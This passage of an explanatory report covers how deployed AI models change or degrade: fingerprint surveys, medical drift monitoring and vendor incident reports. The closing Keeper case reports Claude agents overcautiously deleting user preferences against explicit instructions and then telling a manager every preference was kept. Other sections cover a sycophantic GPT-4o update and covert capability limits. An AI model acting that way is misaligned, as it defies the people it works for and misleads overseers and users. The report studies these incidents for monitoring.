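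Suppose the energy supplier measures 90 per cent accuracy in March and a colleague measures 85 per cent in June. If the name always refers to the same system, the difference must come from chance or from how they ran the tests. Otherwise, the host may also have changed the system. The March result may be true of the March system, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system now in use. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim "unbound". A regulator that approves a model before release has the same problem, as does a buyer who relies on the developer's tests but uses another host's copy.

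A model can behave differently under the same name without any dishonesty by its host. The host may release an update to a few customers at a time, or use different filters in different countries. A dishonest host, however, could adjust a new configuration to give the old answers to well-known test questions. To catch this, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test questions and keeping others secret. If only the answers to the secret questions change, the host has probably adapted to the public ones.

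To see how stable model names are in practice, the researchers examined the system fingerprint, a value that OpenAI returns with some answers. OpenAI describes it in its documentation as identifying the backend configuration, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names, 69,600 in total. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from one account, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. Four of the names include a date, which customers commonly take to mean that the model will not change.

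| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The fingerprints contain some information about the model. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that it sent requests for gpt-4o to that version. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no fingerprints with any other model name.

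The fingerprint is useless as an alarm, however, because even for the most stable model name, two answers picked at random from the survey would have different fingerprints at least 81 per cent of the time. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer interface leaves it out.

A new fingerprint does not necessarily mean that the model behaves differently. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the value covers, but a change of server or software could alter it while the weights stay the same. Each model name also had many fingerprints in use, so a customer could see a new one just because a different server handled the request. The survey did not test whether answers with different fingerprints differed in content or quality. Ristea and Mavroudis treat the variation as noise that a behavioural test must tolerate.

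This helps explain why *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found no changes at OpenAI. It compared averages over 24 hourly samples, which would barely change if requests rotate among many nearly equivalent servers. For example, it detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which later had 129 fingerprints in the survey. The two studies covered different months, so they don't show that OpenAI's answers stayed the same while these fingerprints changed. The tracking study also used a single one-letter prompt and a strict threshold, so it could have missed small changes or changes that affect only certain subjects.

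### When users say a model has become worse

Complaints that ChatGPT was getting worse led to an early study of how models change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). It found that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than in March. Later researchers pointed out that the study compared two openly different versions, so it did not show that a model had secretly changed behind a fixed version name. The study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced those models many times.

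Complaints can also increase because users expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. Visitors can choose either answer, call it a tie or vote that "both are bad", and they see the models' names only after voting. The study used votes on models that should not have changed, because they were either dated versions or had published weights.

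The basic analysis estimates the chance of a "both are bad" vote on pair p after t months as

α_p + βt

Each pair has its own starting level α_p, so a change in which models the website offered can't produce the trend β by itself. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, while "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent overall. The share of these votes rose for all 14 pairs that visitors had judged at least 50 times in each of 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent.

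In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share should have fallen if visitors had become less careful or if some models had become worse than others.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so the rise was not just a result of new visitors. The chance that a new visitor's first vote was "both are bad" also rose, by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend, because the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English questions. But the researchers could not read the questions or answers, and they identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

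The fingerprint survey raises another doubt, because a model with a dated name may not have kept the same configuration. But pairs of open-weight models showed an even steeper trend of 2.12 points a month, and the trend was similar across many models from different developers. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues measured the monthly changes using only pairs without that model, then subtracted them from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Rising standards are a better explanation than separate changes to individual models, which are unlikely to match so closely.

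Models improved so much during the study that an average model from the last month would have scored about 78 per cent against an average model from the first. Yet "both are bad" votes across the whole website rose from 19.4 to 20.6 per cent. The study doesn't show whether people expected better answers or just noticed more mistakes, or how fast standards have risen since August 2024.

A buyer can check for the same effect by saving some answers when it first tests a model. If the energy supplier's staff become less satisfied, the supplier can mix the saved answers with new ones and ask staff to rate them all without telling them which are which. If the saved answers get lower ratings than they did originally, the staff have become harder to please. If the new answers get lower ratings than the saved ones on comparable complaints, the system's answers have probably become worse.

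## Monitoring accuracy when the world changes and the model does not

Drift can make a model less accurate while its files still match their hashes and the statistical tests for a changed model find nothing.

### How an unchanged model loses accuracy

Suppose a hospital buys a risk score that estimates each patient's chance of needing intensive care within a day. The model's inputs, x, include age, blood tests and diagnosis codes, and the outcome, y, is what happens to the patient. The model learned from earlier patients to estimate P(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs.

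The inputs can change. If a nearby hospital closes, the hospital using the score may have to apply it to many patients over 85. The score may remain accurate for them, but it may not if the training data included few such patients.

How often an outcome occurs can also change. After a bad winter, the patients who deteriorate may have the same symptoms as before, but there are fewer of them, so the score overestimates the risk.

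Finally, the same inputs can come to predict different outcomes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccines existed, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated.

New equipment or coding rules can cause such changes even when the patients stay the same. If a new analyser reads 10 per cent higher, a patient with a reading of 2.2 is as ill as one who used to have 2.0. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in banking, where a credit score treats recent enquiries about a customer as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's file for marketing, every customer looks riskier even though their actual risk has not changed.

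### The population stability index

The most common check in banking is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts cases into bins, by the value of one input or by the model's score, and compares the share q_j in each bin when the model was built with the share p_j now:

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

Suppose the hospital divided its risk scores into four bins that each held 25 per cent of patients, and the shares have since changed to 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

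| Bin | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Highest risk | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |
| Total | | | 0.228 |

By the customary thresholds, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher value may require rebuilding the model. The hospital's 0.23 therefore calls for an investigation. But Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, the documentation of a statistics program, sets the threshold for a severe difference at 0.2.

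*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not derive them from a tolerable size of shift or from the effects of chance. In the paper's simulations with 50 customers in ten equally common categories, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6 per cent of samples even though nothing had changed. With 200 customers, this almost never happened. Chance alone produces an average index of roughly (number of categories − 1) / (number of customers), which is 0.18 for ten categories and 50 customers.

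With the hospital's four bins and a sample of more than about 35 patients, chance would produce an index as high as 0.23 less than 5 per cent of the time. A hospital with thousands of patients can be sure that the change is real, but the index doesn't show whether the change makes the score less accurate. Even so, *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a 2026 proposal for medical AI, gives an index above 0.25 as its example of when to raise an alert.

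### Tests, running totals and labelled cases

A two-sample test replaces the fixed threshold with a p-value, but in a large sample it can flag trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues compared two samples of 100,000 customers between which the share of men rose from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of 0.15 per cent, although a bank would not rebuild a model over such a small change. Potgieter and colleagues suggest testing whether any category has moved by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance, such as 5 percentage points.

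For images or long patient records, researchers often compute the maximum mean discrepancy on a compressed version of the inputs or on the model's predictions. They also use this statistic to compare samples of a language model's answers.

Sequential detectors also work on streams of medical data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, lists several medical monitors that use one called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In a simple version, the detector updates a total C each day:

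C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the day's measurement, μ its normal value and k an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose 10 per cent of blood results are normally missing when the model makes its prediction, k is 2 points and the detector raises an alarm when C exceeds 10. If the missing share rises to 15 per cent, C grows by 3 points a day and triggers an alarm on the fourth day. A rise to 11 per cent never triggers one because it is within the allowance.

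A hospital that tests 91 inputs separately, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, should expect four or five false alarms each round. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends methods that limit the share of alarms that are false across all the monitors, however long they run.

Only labelled cases, those whose outcome is known, show directly whether predictions are still right. Three measures matter here:

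- AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the tests for changed models, shows how well a score ranks patients who had the outcome above those who did not.
- Calibration compares predicted risks with actual frequencies. A calibration slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, relative to the average.
- Precision is the share of flagged patients who really had the outcome.

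Input checks are harder to apply to general language models, which accept any text. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that an input's similarity to earlier data is a much poorer guide to such a model's performance, and proposes monitoring the model's capabilities instead. The energy supplier could still track the daily share of complaints its model labels urgent, and have staff label a random sample each week.

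### When the patients look the same but accuracy falls

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four became less accurate, even though nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds.

| System | AUROC before release | AUROC after the first six months | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope after the first six months | Usual wait for outcomes |
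|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D: adverse outcomes after scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

Calibration usually deteriorated before AUROC did. In System A's first six months, its calibration slope fell to 0.88, while its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

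Monitoring the patients' characteristics would have given little warning. Changes in demographics had almost no association with the loss of calibration in any of the four systems (the standardised coefficient for System A was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero). Missing inputs had a much stronger association (−0.42 for System A). Staff were recording vital signs later, and more laboratory results were still pending when the model made its prediction. The hospital could have detected these delays without waiting for outcomes. These are associations in four anonymous systems from one organisation, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline.

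A model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment is a smaller example. In *From prediction to practice* (2026), researchers ran it for 13 months without acting on its predictions. Its AUROC on 5,882 appointments was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation. The model's most important input was the coded reason for the appointment. "None Given" made up about 14 per cent of these codes in most of the training years but only 5 to 6 per cent later in the project. If the hospital had tracked only whether the reason was missing, the stability index for this change would have been about 0.09, just low enough to need no action under the customary thresholds.

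### When the alarm sounds but accuracy holds

Data can change without lowering a model's average performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They used 239,235 X-rays from three hospital sites in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. A two-sample test on the images and the model's predictions detected the first wave after some delay, but the model's average AUROC did not change meaningfully. The X-rays had changed, but the average showed no meaningful decline for retraining to fix. It could still hide worse performance on one of the 14 conditions.

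The same test also missed some large changes. Artificially raising the share of male patients never triggered an alarm in samples of 500 X-rays, and triggered one in samples of 4,000 only after an increase of 40 per cent. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 images.

The time window also affects whether a test detects a shift. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated deploying a model that predicts in-hospital deaths, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their test found no shift when it pooled data from the pandemic period, but it found one in April 2020 with a 14-day moving window. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, which coincided with a 0.12 drop in AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases. It found no shift at two other hospitals after they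 upgraded to a more sensitive heart test.

### When outcomes become rarer

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that the US veterans' health service uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. They applied the original formula to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans. AUROC remained stable, but precision among the riskiest 10 per cent fell from 18.3 per cent in the first year to 14.3 per cent in the last, resulting in about 18,000 more false alarms.

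Most of this decline occurred because the outcome became less common while the score kept flagging 10 per cent of veterans every year. The outcome's frequency fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, mainly during the pandemic. Even if the score had caught the same share of outcomes as at the start, its precision would have dropped to about 14.4 per cent. Kolla and colleagues also found large shifts in 19 inputs, but rebuilding the score without the inputs they suspected of causing the drift did not reduce it.

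Rarer outcomes don't always explain so much of a drop in performance. *BadDomains* describes a deployed system that detects phishing websites when someone registers their addresses. Phishing fell from 0.85 to 0.15 per cent of registrations, and the system's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of phishing sites caught, dropped from 0.79 to 0.17. If precision and the share caught both started at 0.79, the lower frequency alone would have reduced F1 only to about 0.53, so something else probably changed.

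### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Outcomes are often known too late to serve as a warning. A bank that predicts defaults over 12 months has to wait a year to check its predictions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography system, followed women for 39 months in its retrospective part. When the researchers later ran the system at 12 sites without affecting care, a shift in the data meant its threshold needed recalibrating.

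Some outcomes are never observed. A bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. The Toronto study counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who died soon after discharge appears in the data as a survivor. Software that extracts diagnoses from doctors' notes can provide labels quickly, but drift can make those labels wrong too, as Kore and colleagues point out.

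Staff can also change the outcomes by acting on the predictions. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without help, and early treatment prevents 15 of those 30 from deteriorating. The records then show a precision of 15 per cent instead of 30, because each patient helped is counted as a false alarm. If the vendor retrains on these records, the new model will score such patients as lower risk and may stop flagging them.

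A silent trial, like the one for MRI appointments, avoids this because nobody acts on the predictions. Once the system is in use, the hospital can record how staff respond to each alert and account for those responses. Hiding alerts for a random group of patients would give a cleaner comparison, but it could be unethical if the alerts help.

### Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing the model. If outcomes have become rarer but the patients who have them look the same as before, the correction is simple:

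new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

π is the old frequency of the outcome and π′ is the new one. With the veterans' figures, the odds fall by about 22 per cent, so a predicted risk of 20 per cent becomes about 16 per cent.

This correction is wrong if outcomes became rarer because the hospital now treats healthier patients. The model already gives these patients lower scores because its input data reflects their better health, so the correction would count the same change twice. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, cites research in which confusing these two kinds of change made calibration worse.

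Recalibration usually keeps patients in the same order, so it can't fix poor ranking, as in Kopanitsa's System D. It would not have helped the veterans' score either, because the same people would still make up the top 10 per cent. The health service could instead flag fewer people, but it would then miss more who need help.

Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Retraining can restore a model's ability to rank cases, but it needs recent outcomes and has its own risks. In the Toronto simulation, the best schedule updated the model every 120 days with data from the previous 60 days. Longer training periods made the model lose useful patterns learned from older data.

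Subasri and colleagues report that retraining after drift alarms raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is at best barely better than guessing. Their simulation supports retraining in principle but is weak evidence of how much a hospital would gain.

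Withdrawing a model makes sense when its errors could cause serious harm and nobody can correct it quickly. Withdrawal requires staff who can still do the work without the model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* warns that healthcare workers may lose skills by relying on such models, which would make the models hard to switch off.

### Dividing the work between vendor and customer

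The customer has data on what happened to its patients but often can't change the model. The vendor usually can, but it doesn't have that data.

| Task | Customer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor inputs | Can check everything it sends | Can compare many customers, if it receives their data |
| Measure accuracy | Can do so once outcomes arrive | Needs outcomes from customers |
| Recalibrate | Can adjust numerical scores itself, or change the threshold if the product allows it | Can do so for each customer, with that customer's outcomes |
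| Retrain | Needs the weights and the right to modify them | Can do so, but needs recent outcomes |
| Withdraw | Can stop using the system immediately | Can stop supplying it to everyone |

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift while healthcare organisations check whether the system is safe in their own workflow. It acknowledges that data held in separate organisations may limit this arrangement. The title of a 2025 interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, refers to the risk that nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring.

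Customers and vendors also need to distinguish drift from an attack. Guidance from the NSA and its partners suggests that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be tampering. This rule is only rough, because a pandemic or a new laboratory analyser can change the data suddenly. A hospital that sees an abrupt change should check its equipment and coding records as well as its security logs.

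### What medical-device regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends monitoring AI-equipped medical devices after release but is still working out what that monitoring should involve. Its draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, recommends that manufacturers generally have a plan to identify and respond to changes in performance.

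Later that year, FDA's *Request for Public Comment* noted that many AI devices are tested mainly retrospectively or on fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. According to MedTech Dive, the agency asked which performance measures to use, where to get data after release, what should trigger further assessment and how people interact with the devices. It was especially interested in methods already used clinically at large scale. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) contrasts this emphasis on continuous monitoring with the agency's earlier guidance on real-world evidence, which mostly concerned one-off studies.

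The request was a consultation and created no new duties. Quality rules already require manufacturers to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups and the device maker Olympus want the FDA to rely on these rules. But complaints are a poor way to detect drift, because a doctor who sees one wrong risk estimate can't tell that the whole score has lost its calibration.

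*AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the FDA's priorities for 2026, but describes them as still to come. The agency also planned to finalise guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get specified future changes approved in advance. With such a plan, a vendor could retrain a drifting model without a new application each time, if it can get outcome data from its customers.

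## Incident reports of altered or degraded models

Vendors can search their own records for the cause of a change, which outsiders measuring an endpoint cannot do, and a few vendors have published what they found after users complained.

### Anthropic's server faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that the company introduced into its servers within three weeks. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

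The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities with 16 bits, but the chip carried out some steps with 32, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and models.

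The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others. Customers who used the same model through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. The other two faults did not affect those clouds.

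Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. It reversed the wrong setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, although the routing fix did not reach Amazon's service until 18 September. The compiler bug took longer to trace. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, reported on 9 September that the company had resolved two faults. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected the Opus 3 model.

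Anthropic's benchmarks had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

A customer's own tests could easily have missed the routing fault in its early weeks. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, a test of 50 requests would have included no misrouted ones about two times in three. The same test run during the worst hour would almost certainly have included several.

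Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also checks for unexpected characters before each release and replaced the approximate method with a slightly slower exact one.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later wave of complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March, it released a change meant to reduce the cost of resuming a session after more than an hour. The change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing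 track of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

These changes affected users of Claude Code and two related products, with the models Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and, for the word limits, Opus 4.7. They did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API, so a buyer of Claude Code who monitored only the API would not have detected them.

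Users noticed the change first. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code before researching the problem. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, judged that her findings were consistent with Anthropic's explanation, though the explanation did not confirm all of them. Such logs are useful evidence that customers can keep without the vendor's help.

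The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, the memory bug 15 days and the word limits four days. Anthropic lowered the effort setting deliberately, after its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company says it explained the change in a message inside the product. Most users kept the new default, but Anthropic reversed it because of user complaints.

The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also masked it when staff tried to reproduce it. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3 per cent drop on one test only when it ran a broader set of tests, removing the prompt's lines one at a time.

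A drop that small is hard for a customer to detect. A customer comparing two separate samples would need about 3,000 questions in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run broad tests for each model whenever it edits the system prompt, and to roll out more gradually any changes that might reduce quality. It also gave its code-review tool access to more of the surrounding code. When the company retested the faulty change with that extra context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

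### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers like those that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

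ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

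The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial and released the update.

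OpenAI has since made such behaviour a possible reason to block a release, even when metrics are good, and added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done with this one. Cryptographic checks would not have helped customers, because OpenAI had approved the new weights and could have signed them.

### Changes to Grok's system prompt

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved three times in 2025 because of instructions added to its prompt. The company explained each case in posts on the social network X.

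In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out. He did not disclose how long the instruction had been there. Apparently, one employee could edit a public chatbot's prompt without a second person's approval.

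At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to users on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed the same day. The next day, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review. It promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor answers around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts. This is the clearest case of tampering among those covered here. An intruder with stolen access credentials might be able to make the same kind of edit.

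The July failure was an accident, according to xAI. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other software restored old instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to fear offending people. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. Users spread screenshots, and xAI began investigating the next morning. The company removed the instructions after they had been active for about 16 hours and promised more testing of the complete system. Reviewing edits to the main prompt was not enough to prevent this failure, because the instructions came from elsewhere in the software.

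### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered the quality of some answers without telling the users affected. The system card for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, described safeguards against using the model to develop rival frontier models. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, preserves the original wording. The safeguards applied to requests about topics such as software for large training runs and AI chip design, and Anthropic said they "will not be visible to the user". According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they could rewrite the prompt, push the model's activations in a chosen direction or add a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

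The company argued that its terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models, and that it did not want to speed up developers who ignored them. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. A user who gets a refusal can turn to another tool, but a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may mistake it for the model's best effort. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions from people with quite different views on AI safety:

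- Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling".
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.
- Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others.
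- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the limits could also hinder people who use AI to study diseases such as cancer.

On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. According to Anthropic's revised system card, users of its apps now get a notice when an Opus model answers a flagged request. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen to let another model answer. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

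People discovered the hidden limits within hours because Anthropic had described them in a public document. The statistical tests for a changed model would probably have missed them. Those tests use prompts such as a single letter or a passage from Wikipedia, which would not set off a safeguard aimed at AI development, and customers had no earlier version of Fable 5 to compare with.

### The accusations of November 2026

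The news site Freedom Bunker (2026) describes several developers' complaints in late November that Claude had secretly damaged their work. A developer called Astropulse reported that an image model built with Claude still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work.

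The matchmaking company Keeper published much more evidence when its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, released a timeline and redacted extracts from its records. In October, Keeper's staff told Claude to keep all the preferences that members had stated about a partner's looks, including skin tone, unless they made the matching less accurate. Claude agreed, but helper agents working under it then labelled ethnicity and skin tone as protected traits and set them aside. On 22 October, a reviewing agent concluded that a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude described the deletion as fixing a problem. In November, Claude drafted a message telling a manager that every preference was included.

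According to Keeper, about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. If someone asked for "light skin and blue eyes", the rule deleted the eye colour as well as the skin colour. It also deleted mentions of features that the matching model did not track, such as freckles. This looks more like a badly written rule than a careful plan.

One of the people Kozloski invited to check the logs, who writes as Crémieux, disputed that Claude had acted silently. On 22 October, Claude had told the engineer that the fix dropped those preferences, and one line of the summary submitted with the code mentioned it. No human at Keeper had read all the code. Kozloski replied that a paid model should not need such supervision to follow its instructions.

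Some of the other evidence is weak because of how people obtained it. Kozloski discovered the rule by asking Neon whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and another developer asked Neon to look for unnecessary restrictions. Such questions encourage a model to find fault, although Keeper's records can be checked without relying on Neon's opinion. One user got Claude itself to describe the Keeper case as sabotage. *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, a report in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, quotes the software entrepreneur Drew Breunig, who objects that asking a model proves nothing. A model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise, whether or not it made a bad choice.

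Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed the behaviour to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He confirmed that the hidden safeguards had operated for the first two days after Fable 5's release. According to El Observador, he acknowledged that Anthropic had limited the AI-research abilities of the newer Fable 5.2, but said this made the model less capable without silently sabotaging anyone's work. He added that models trained without this change were overcautious too.

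The dates support part of his answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, more than two weeks after the rule was added to Keeper's software, and the record of that code change names Opus 5.5. The limits on Fable 5.2 therefore can't explain the Keeper case.

Anthropic has acknowledged that it hid limits for two days in June and later reduced Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research. Keeper's records are good evidence that Claude acted against instructions and gave misleading reports. None of this shows that Anthropic trained it to do so. The entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon asked the company for independent tests. A useful test would give several models the same tasks from a clean start, repeat each task many times and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. It would also need equally difficult tasks unrelated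 to AI research. If Claude did unusually badly only on AI research, that would suggest a limit there, but it would not show whether the limit was intentional.

### Causes and time to detection

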